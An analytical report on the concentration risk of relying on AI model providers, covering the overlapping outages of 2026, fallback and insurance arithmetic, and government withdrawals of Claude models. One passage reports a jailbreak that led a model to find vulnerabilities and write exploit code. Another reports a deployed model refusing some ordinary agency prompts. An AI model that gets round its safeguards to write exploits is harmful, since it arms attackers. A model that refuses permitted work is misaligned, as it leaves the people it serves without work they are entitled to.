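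Sources disagree about the start times, mainly because some give the time a fault began and others the time a company first mentioned it. OpenAI dated its routing error to 14:43, but Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a record of the company's status messages, lists the first message at 14:58. Anthropic's first message about the main incident came at 13:26, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* dates Claude's errors to about 13:23 but calls Grok's failure at 13:30 the earliest confirmed one. A separate 22-minute incident with Claude Sonnet 5 that day, recorded in IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), may have added to the confusion.

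Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Users complained about it, and outside monitoring recorded a burst of failed requests between about 14:45 and 15:15, as Tauschek notes. Google posted no incident for that day.

The disruption affected organisations that had bought from more than one provider. Duke University's IT office, for example, had to handle the Claude and OpenAI failures as one service issue, according to its notice, *AI* (2026). In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) observed that outages are common but all three services going down at once is unusual.

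No common cause has emerged. Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare reported no large outage at the time that could explain all the failures. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, found the next day that no company had linked the incidents. Anthropic announced at 13:41 that it had identified the cause of its errors, but never named the cause in its updates. OpenAI later published a write-up of its own incident. The most revealing statement came from SpaceXAI, which apologised on the day of the outages to Grok's users and also "to our impacted compute partners", as quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

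### Why two rivals can share a building

Anthropic is one of those partners, although SpaceXAI did not say which ones the outage affected. SpaceXAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which owns Colossus, a group of very large data centres in the Memphis area. Colossus has more computing power than Grok needs, and Anthropic has been short of it. The two companies announced a partnership in May 2026.

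The terms became public in a filing that SpaceX had to make before selling shares on the stock market. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, the filing showed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In return, Anthropic gets more than 220,000 graphics processors and over 300 megawatts of power. Particle News' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* reports that either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore also interrupt Anthropic's supply by choosing to end the lease.

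The lease makes it plausible that the Memphis outage caused at least part of Claude's trouble. Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI confirmed that the outage had affected its data centre's customers. However, according to a report carried by Fast Feed, Anthropic did not mention an outside supplier when WIRED asked about the outage. Claude also recovered most of an hour before Grok, but this is weak evidence either way, because a company with machines elsewhere could have moved work out of Memphis before the site recovered.

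The evidence linking ChatGPT's errors to Memphis is much weaker. They began more than an hour after Grok's, and OpenAI blamed its own routing and did not cite an outside supplier to WIRED. Most likely, ChatGPT failed separately, while Claude and Grok may have failed together because of the building they share. Only Anthropic and SpaceXAI can confirm whether the shared building was the cause.

Customers had little chance of knowing about the risk beforehand. Anthropic sends each request to whichever suitable machine is free, and the answer comes back from Anthropic's address whether the chips are in Memphis or in one of Amazon's data centres. Anthropic can also move the work from one week to the next without telling anyone. Even a customer who had read SpaceX's filing would not have known how many of its own requests went through Memphis, or whether Anthropic had enough machines elsewhere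 to do without Memphis.

AI providers do not always name the supplier involved in a failure. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API had problems for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced them to failed network maintenance at "an infrastructure provider", whose automatic defences against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI did not name the company, so a customer who wanted a fallback that used a different supplier would not have known which one to avoid.

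PitchBook treats the Colossus lease as good news, and raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after the filing. That makes sense for Anthropic, because another supplier makes it less dependent on each of the others. But a customer that uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup is more exposed, because the lease gave the two services a new shared point of failure.

### What happens when customers switch

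Rivals with nothing in common can still fail in sequence if the customers of one move to a second faster than the second can serve them. Suppose one provider handles 50% of total demand and two rivals handle 25% each. Each rival can take a fifth more than its usual load, or 5% of total demand. If the large provider fails, the rivals can together absorb 10% of total demand, leaving 40% unserved.

The rivals' existing customers could be affected too. If the displaced customers split evenly, each rival faces 50 points of total demand with capacity for 30. A rival that serves its existing customers first can protect them by turning away most of the newcomers. A rival that accepts requests in the order they arrive will fail to serve 40% of them, including some from its existing customers.

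Most business software also retries failed requests automatically. If the 20 points that a rival could not serve all return at once, on top of the usual flow, it faces 70 points instead of 50. Engineers reduce this danger by making programs wait longer after each failure, and by randomizing the wait so that programs do not all retry together. Google admitted that Service Control lacked this precaution in June 2025, which is why its copies overwhelmed their database as they restarted. Tauschek points out that failures do more harm with AI agents, because one failed request can waste several minutes of work and leave a task half done.

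On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the electricity to one of the three zones in Google's London data centre region. The emergency generators did not start because their controller detected voltage on a second supply line, which staff had disconnected for repairs, and treated that line as a working source. The batteries ran out within minutes.

Software then redirected work to the two zones that still had power. According to Google Cloud (2026), the surge used up those zones' spare capacity and caused errors across the region, including for some customers who had nothing in the failed zone. Some customers tried to move their virtual machines but could not, partly because there was too little capacity. Google's engineers gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity. The main disruption lasted just over six hours.

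Google had designed those zones to back one another up, and they still ran short of capacity. Rival AI companies have less reason to keep expensive chips idle in case a competitor fails. Their customers can pay for reserved capacity with a second provider, and Tauschek advises them to have contracts, capacity and login credentials ready in advance. A business that waits until an outage to open an account will have to compete for capacity with others doing the same.

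There is less evidence that this has happened between AI companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* reported that people moved to Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026, and that activity on those services rose. It did not report that any of them failed. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had trouble on one morning in June 2024. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* raised the possibility of a larger problem but did not establish one.

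Tauschek raises the possibility that retries and switching between services added to the failures of 3 September 2026. The timing fits, because ChatGPT's errors began while Claude and Grok were already in trouble. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which neither supports the idea nor quite rules it out. Routing errors can cause overload, and OpenAI (2026) reported that in July a mistaken settings change sent too much traffic to too few machines, making ChatGPT's website unreliable for 40 minutes. No rival had failed then, but heavy traffic from other services would leave less margin for such a mistake.

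### How often the main services are down

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the providers' own published availability figures in early September 2026. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. That is about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and about 13 for Claude's website.

These numbers are less precise than they look. OpenAI warns in its incident notice *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) that it averages its figures over all types of customer, model and error. A company that depends on one model could have had a much worse quarter than the average, or no trouble at all.

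AI services look less reliable when measured by incident counts. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counted 24 incidents announced by Anthropic that month, lasting about 89 hours in total, and 14 announced by OpenAI, lasting about 45 hours. Most of those hours cannot have been complete outages, because a provider may keep an incident open for hours while a small share of requests fails. Google announced no incidents for Gemini in January, and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) announced none either. That may reflect how readily a company announces its problems as much as how often it has them, and IsDown cautions against comparing providers directly.

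If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently at the rates Notebookcheck gives, they would be down together for about eleven minutes a year. On the morning of 3 September, they were down together for at least 34 minutes. A single morning is weak evidence of a link, since outages last an hour or more and any overlap is likely to be long. But it is a reason not to assume that the two fail independently.

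The figures suggest that a second provider still helps. Claude's website was down for about five hours longer than ChatGPT over those 90 days. Even if all of ChatGPT's downtime had coincided with Claude's, a Claude customer with ChatGPT in reserve would have had a working service for those five hours, provided that OpenAI could handle the extra demand. The true benefit was probably larger, because long overlaps like the one in September are rare enough to make the news.

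## How much a local fallback helps, in numbers

A second rented provider may fail for the same reason as the first. A server in an organisation's own building is less likely to fail for that reason, but it will probably break down more often than a service run by specialists. The calculations below show which of these differences matters more. Their uptimes, numbers of firms and sums of money are illustrative unless a source is named.

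### One provider or a thousand servers

Suppose 1,000 firms all use one provider, whose service works 99.5% of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were close to that in mid-2026. Each firm is without the service for 43.8 of the year's 8,760 hours, and all the firms are without it at the same time.

Now suppose each firm runs a model on its own server instead. The servers work 99% of the time and fail independently, so a fault in one doesn't make a fault in another more likely. Each firm loses 87.6 hours a year, twice as many as before, but the firms lose them at different times. About 10 are down at any moment. More than 20 are down at once for only about 13 hours a year, and more than 30 for about two seconds.

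Averaged over the year, 5 firms are down under the shared provider and 10 under separate servers. If harm is proportional to the number of firms down, local deployment is therefore twice as bad. But suppose that harm grows with the square of that number, so that twice as many failures do four times the damage. The average of the square is then:

One shared provider: 0.005 × 1,000² = 5,000

Separate servers: 10² + 9.9 = 109.9

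The 9.9 is the variance of the number of firms down (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), which accounts for how that number varies around its average of 10. On this measure, local deployment is about 45 times better, even though each firm is without its model for twice as long.

Squaring is a convenient choice, and nobody has measured how harm grows with the number down, but the result doesn't depend on squaring. If harm grows as any power of that number, separate servers are better when doubling the number multiplies the harm by more than about 2.2. Doubling would multiply the harm by 2 if harm were proportional to the number, so separate servers are better even if harm grows only slightly faster than proportionally.

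The servers don't have to be perfectly independent either. If 1% of each server's downtime came from faults that hit all thousand at once, such as bad software updates, the figure of 110 would rise to about 208. It would reach the provider's 5,000 only if about half the downtime came from such faults.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

Harm rises faster than the number of firms disrupted at once if those firms normally cover for one another. A town's bakeries, for example, can serve each other's customers until the mill that supplies them all stops. Harm also rises faster when repairers are scarce, because contractors who could repair ten firms' systems in a day might need months to repair a thousand.

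*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. This is a conjecture, based partly on what happened to construction and aviation when terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

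For some work, harm may grow more slowly than the number of failures. A law firm that loses its drafting software the day before a deadline may lose the client, but if every law firm loses it, the court will probably extend the deadline. Concentration is much less worrying for that kind of work than for food supply or payments.

The example also shows why firms may not choose the arrangement that is best for everyone. A firm that leaves the shared provider for its own server doubles its downtime, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied a similar conflict among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank makes its own failure less likely by spreading its investments, but if all banks spread them the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

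### The server as a fallback

A firm does not have to choose between the two. It can use the provider on ordinary days and keep the server as a fallback, provided that the local model can do the job. The firm then loses service only when both are down. With independent failures, that happens for this share of the time:

0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 26 minutes a year

Now suppose that a tenth of the provider's downtime also disables the server for the same reason, perhaps because both depend on one cloud company's sign-in system. The sum becomes:

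(0.1 × 0.005) + (0.9 × 0.005 × 0.01) = 0.000545, or about 4.8 hours a year

The shared cause accounts for 4.4 of those hours, and independent failures that happen to overlap account for only 24 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for more and less reliable servers, with uptime figures that count only the server's own faults.

| Server's own uptime | Nothing shared with the provider | 1% of provider downtime also disables the server | 10% of provider downtime also disables the server |
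|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 99% | 26 minutes | 52 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.4 hours |

A fallback's independence from the provider matters more than its own uptime. For a firm with a server that works 99% of the time and a 10% overlap with the provider, spending heavily to make the server ten times more reliable would save about 20 minutes of downtime a year, while removing the overlap would save more than four hours. A server that is broken one day in ten but shares nothing with the provider does as well as a flawless server with a 10% overlap.

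These figures assume that the switch is instant and the server is ready. If the provider's 43.8 hours of downtime come as 20 separate outages, and staff take five minutes to switch each time, the firm loses another 100 minutes. An idle server can also break without anyone noticing. If that happens once a year and staff test the server monthly, the fault goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. That cuts the server's uptime from 99% to about 95% and raises the 26 minutes to more than two hours. A firm can largely avoid unnoticed faults by running some of its everyday work on the server.

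### The same overlap can do very different amounts of harm

If all 1,000 firms keep a fallback, it matters whether one fault disables every fallback or different faults disable different ones. The average firm loses 4.8 hours in both of the last two rows of this table.

| Arrangement for 1,000 firms | Average hours lost per firm per year | Harm, if it grows with the square of the number down |
|---|---|---|
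| One shared provider, no fallback | 43.8 | 5,000 |
| Separate servers only | 87.6 | 110 |
| Shared provider, independent fallbacks | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shared provider; a tenth of its downtime disables every fallback | 4.8 | 500 |
| Shared provider; a tenth of firms have fallbacks that always fail with it | 4.8 | 59 |

If one fault can disable every fallback, the firms' outages cause more total harm than if the firms had only their own servers, even though each firm is down for far less time. If one fault can disable the fallbacks of only a tenth of the firms, the harm is about an eighth as large. A regulator who knew only the average downtime could not tell these two cases apart.

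Reliability engineers have the same difficulty. They usually describe the overlap with a single number, the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that disable its whole group of backups. It remains the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). That paper found that how often two components fail together does not determine how often 30 will. It set several mathematical models to the same beta factor for pairs of components, then applied them to systems of 30. In the most strained scenario, the average number of components that failed together at the first breakdown ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model.

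According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear plant controls, a common-cause failure requires both a fault and a coupling, which is a condition that lets the fault reach several components. In Google's outage of June 2025, the blank policy was the fault, and the database that copied it to every region within seconds was the coupling. Customers can't prevent faults in a provider's software, but they can remove couplings between the provider and their own fallback, for instance by using a different sign-in system. Using different kinds of equipment reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them, according to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), which is also about nuclear plants.

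The size of the overlap is also hard to measure. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have plenty of data on how often a component fails but very little on how often components fail together. Similarly, AI providers publish their availability, but nobody publishes the share of outages that would also have disabled a particular customer's fallback.

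A firm needs years of its own outage records to judge how often its fallback will fail. Suppose a provider has ten outages a year and the firm's fallback has worked in all of them for two years. Even if the fallback had a one-in-ten chance of failing in each outage, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no failures in that time (0.9^20). Checking directly for dependencies the fallback shares with the provider is quicker than waiting for them to cause a failure.

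### Separating shared from separate risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put the distinction between shared and separate failures into a formula. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though they write in their own names. They consider a large group of AI agents and write the harm from agent number *k* as:

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

J is a shock that can reach the whole group, such as a faulty update to a model that all the agents use. It has size M with probability p, and is otherwise zero. aₖ measures how exposed agent k is to the shock, and ξₖ is the harm from that agent's own mistakes. As the group grows, the average harm from these separate mistakes settles at μ, but the shock does not average out because it reaches every exposed agent at once.

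They then calculate the expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If the average exposure is 1, w is the share of outcomes that counts as the worst, and the shock is no more common than that, the shortfall for a very large group approaches:

(M × p) ÷ w + μ

In their example, a shock of size 1 has a 3% chance of occurring, and separate mistakes cause an average harm of 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the shortfall, or average harm in those outcomes, is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Average harm over all outcomes is only 0.18. Adding agents cannot reduce the shortfall below 0.75, whereas without the shock it would fall towards 0.15.

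By the same measure, an average of 500 of the thousand firms are down in the worst 1% of hours if they share a provider, compared with about 19 if they have separate servers.

In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single agent needs $2,245 in reserve to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because they rarely have bad outcomes at the same time. If the 256 agents share one model, each needs $782.

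They chose these parameters to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. They add that the chance of a group-wide shock may be impossible to estimate well, because an industry may have seen one such event or none. The mathematics shows that a shared model leaves a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce, but not whether that risk is large.

According to their paper, agents that respond to one another can fail together even if they share no model, provided that they rely on one another more heavily under stress. In one simulation with no shared model, the shortfall was still about 70% higher than the average harm. The paper presents it as a conjecture that real agents behave this way. If they do, a firm that runs its own model would still be exposed through the agents its model deals with.

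### Why insurers struggle to price a shared failure

Insurance works best when few clients have a bad year at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim every year. Expected claims are $10 million a year, so each client must pay at least $10,000. If the claims are independent, they exceed $20 million only about once in 670 years, so the insurer can manage with a $10 million reserve on top of the premiums. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve adds $800 to each client's premium.

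Now suppose every claim comes from the failure of one AI provider. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs a reserve of $990 million, which at 8% adds about $79,000 to each premium. Few firms would pay $89,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. A smaller reserve would lower the premium, but the insurer could then fail when the claims arrived.

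Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reach the same conclusion without numbers. They find that losses from the failure of a widely used model would not meet the requirement that insured losses be independent, would have no clear upper limit, and would need a higher premium than clients would accept. They examined public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers such a failure across insurers' clients.

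Insurers cover hurricanes, which also damage many insured buildings at once. But a hurricane is an outside event with a measurable strength, as Leung and colleagues point out, and there is no comparable measure for a defective model update. A hurricane also strikes one region, so a global insurer can offset the losses with premiums from elsewhere, while a model provider's customers may be on every continent.

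Insurers already face this problem, which they call accumulation risk, with cloud computing. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes losses that hit many policies together as the industry's core challenge and warns that they could threaten insurers' solvency. *Cloud outages put cyber coverage under new pressure*, in Insurance Business, reports that many insurers are reviewing how much they will pay for cloud failures and how long an outage must last before cover begins. A policy with an eight-hour threshold, for example, would have paid nothing for Cloudflare's June 2025 outage, which lasted about two and a half hours.

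Insurers usually limit or refuse cover for AI. Trout and colleagues report that insurers exclude large outages at model providers and cap payouts at tens of millions of dollars per policy. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market. Trout and colleagues nevertheless concede that the danger may be smaller than the concentration of providers suggests, because most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

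Analysts at Guy Carpenter, which arranges insurance for insurers, argued at a meeting of the Casualty Actuarial Society that AI alone does not create the kinds of single point of failure that catastrophe models usually cover. They did expect it to make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe, according to the society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. Their view is plausible for outages that begin at a cloud company, which insurers already study, but less convincing for a defective model update, which could reach customers through several clouds at once.

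Leung and colleagues compare six possible remedies, including mutual pools, catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee. Catastrophe bonds pay out when a defined event occurs, but nobody has agreed on an event that tracks customers' actual losses from an AI failure. Customers can already reduce their dependence on one provider by adding a second source. This would make their losses less likely to coincide if that source has real capacity. To reward this with lower premiums, insurers would need to know which clients have done it. Trout and colleagues find that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same model providers, clouds and tools.

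## When a government or a provider withdraws a model

The calculations above treat an interruption as a fault that engineers will repair. But a company or government can also withdraw a working model. Better machines don't help then, and the model stays unavailable until someone changes the decision. This happened to users of Anthropic's Claude models twice in 2026. In February the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and in June an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide.

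### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few trusted partners who use it to find and repair software weaknesses.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls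 against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models before release. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), developers could choose whether to take part.

The directive covered only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An API request identifies the account that pays for it but does not show the nationality of the person using the model. One account may serve thousands of employees, or belong to a business that passes on requests from its own customers. Anthropic's other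 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, during a dispute in which it had a great deal to lose. If the results are right, the order removed very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, although a power to withdraw models quickly could be valuable when the danger is real.

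On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

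Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

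Customers therefore got back a slightly different product. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days. Such complaints are weak evidence, but a classifier that diverts more requests to a less capable model could well cause them. The price also changed for subscribers on several plans, who could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and needed separate usage credits after that.

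### What customers lost in June

Software that called Fable 5 by name stopped working that evening. The programmer Simon Willison recorded a last successful request, then an error message, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to models from many companies, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know whether the model would return. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might be using the model without realising it, because some software automatically adopts a provider's latest release.

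Most of these customers could easily go back to an older model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so anything they had built before 9 June had run on another model, and they could return to Opus 4.8 without changing provider. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check first whether their promises to customers, their data rules or their industry's regulations required new tests. Those tests could take a bank weeks, but a bank with such rules is unlikely to have moved critical work to a three-day-old model. The British hospitals that Al Carns mentioned lost only a trial.

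The same order would have done far more damage a year after release, when customers would have rewritten their instructions, retrained staff and perhaps dropped the older model. The June 2026 withdrawal is good evidence that a government can remove a model worldwide in an evening, but much weaker evidence of what happens when organisations depend on that model.

Such orders may not stay rare. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. According to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, the British MP Tom Tugendhat disagreed and wrote that it was the inevitable result of technology's role in warfare. Bove describes the relationship between Anthropic and the government after access was restored as an uneasy truce, and says the government could still turn Anthropic's models off again.

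A second provider would have kept a Fable 5 customer going in June, since OpenAI's and Google's existing models were unaffected. But a second American provider is subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI in the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so for a short time Washington was restricting the newest models of the two leading providers. An order that also covered older models would be a common-cause failure that no contract with another American company could prevent. A customer that already had an open-weight model could still use it, with some loss of quality.

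The only reason Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for Americans was that it could not tell which users were American. An American employer knows its employees' nationality, or can ask. With a privately licensed copy on its own machines, it might have locked out its foreign staff and kept using the model, provided that its licence and the government allowed this. A British hospital with an identical copy would still have had a working model, but a US order would have prohibited the hospital from using it.

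### The ban on Claude in the US government

The other dispute had begun months earlier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

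In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions on lawful use. Judge Rita Lin gives this account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and remarks that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

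Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The first, from 2010, was meant to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage its systems. The second was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

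Civilian agencies moved much faster. Their internal messages, which the government had to give to the court, are the best record so far of organisations losing a model they were using. The agency that runs the government's shared AI platform suspended every Anthropic model on the day of Trump's order, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. Claude was gone from the Treasury by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

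On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Companies that advise on backups recommend doing this in advance.

Businesses lost work as well. According to Lin's order, a partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations for government contractors described "workflows thrown into disarray", but they were writing to support Anthropic's case and had a reason to stress the damage.

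### What the courts decided

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, just under four weeks after the government-wide ban took effect. The injunction (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) stopped agencies from enforcing the president's order but did not require any of them to resume using Claude.

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation under the 2010 law, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon can still lawfully choose another supplier. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was likely to appeal.

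A different court, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the 2018 law. It declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

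Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still undecided in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, and other agencies may use it.

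### A customer's fear and a supplier's fear

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time" over its views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) put it. Emil Michael, who wrote the department's risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

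That would fairly describe what a provider can do to most customers with API access, but it was wrong about the Pentagon, which had something close to a privately licensed copy. Once Anthropic had delivered the model to the department or its main contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see what anyone typed into it. A deployed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic can improve it only by training a new model, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone relies on it. Anthropic had no technical means of preventing even the two forbidden uses. The government offered no evidence against any of this. Lin wrote that the government had by then backed away from the claim of remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

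A private copy of a model can still refuse requests without any intervention from the supplier, because its training stays in its weights. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a standard commercial version of Claude that declined some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange a more suitable setup. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this kind of failure seriously, and Judge Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that he and Judge Rao had stressed how unpredictable such models are at the hearing in May.

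The department also argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it. Tests might miss such a change. But unpredictability and hidden flaws are problems with every supplier's models, including open-weight ones, so they are a reason to single out Anthropic only if one already distrusts it.

Another worry is the provider's bargaining power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that becomes part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable concern for any customer that needs months to replace a supplier, as the Pentagon apparently did, given its own 180-day deadline. Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company, which would shorten the dependence but not remove it.

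Suppliers have the opposite fear. Anthropic argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also says American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The contractors' associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

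Customers also have reason to care whether their supplier fears punishment. In March, a software company with no view on autonomous weapons could have had to give up either Claude or its military contracts. A supplier that expects punishment may also abandon restrictions that its other customers chose it for.

Neither kind of local copy would have helped an agency that wanted to keep Claude. The ban covered Claude wherever it ran, so a federal office with the weights on its own servers would have had to stop using them. Work continued with substitutes from other providers, like the one Anthropic's partner found for the Food and Drug Administration. An open-weight model from another developer would also have worked.

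### Instability inside AI companies

A company's collapse can also endanger its customers' service. OpenAI came close to collapse after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Customers kept their service during the dispute. The models would have run for some time without most of the staff, but it is unclear how well OpenAI would have handled the next fault.

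Microsoft's customers had some extra protection because Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own cloud under a licence. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft had the rights and the ability to continue if OpenAI disappeared. A privately licensed copy is most useful when a supplier collapses, because the collapse does not make the copy illegal or stop it from running.

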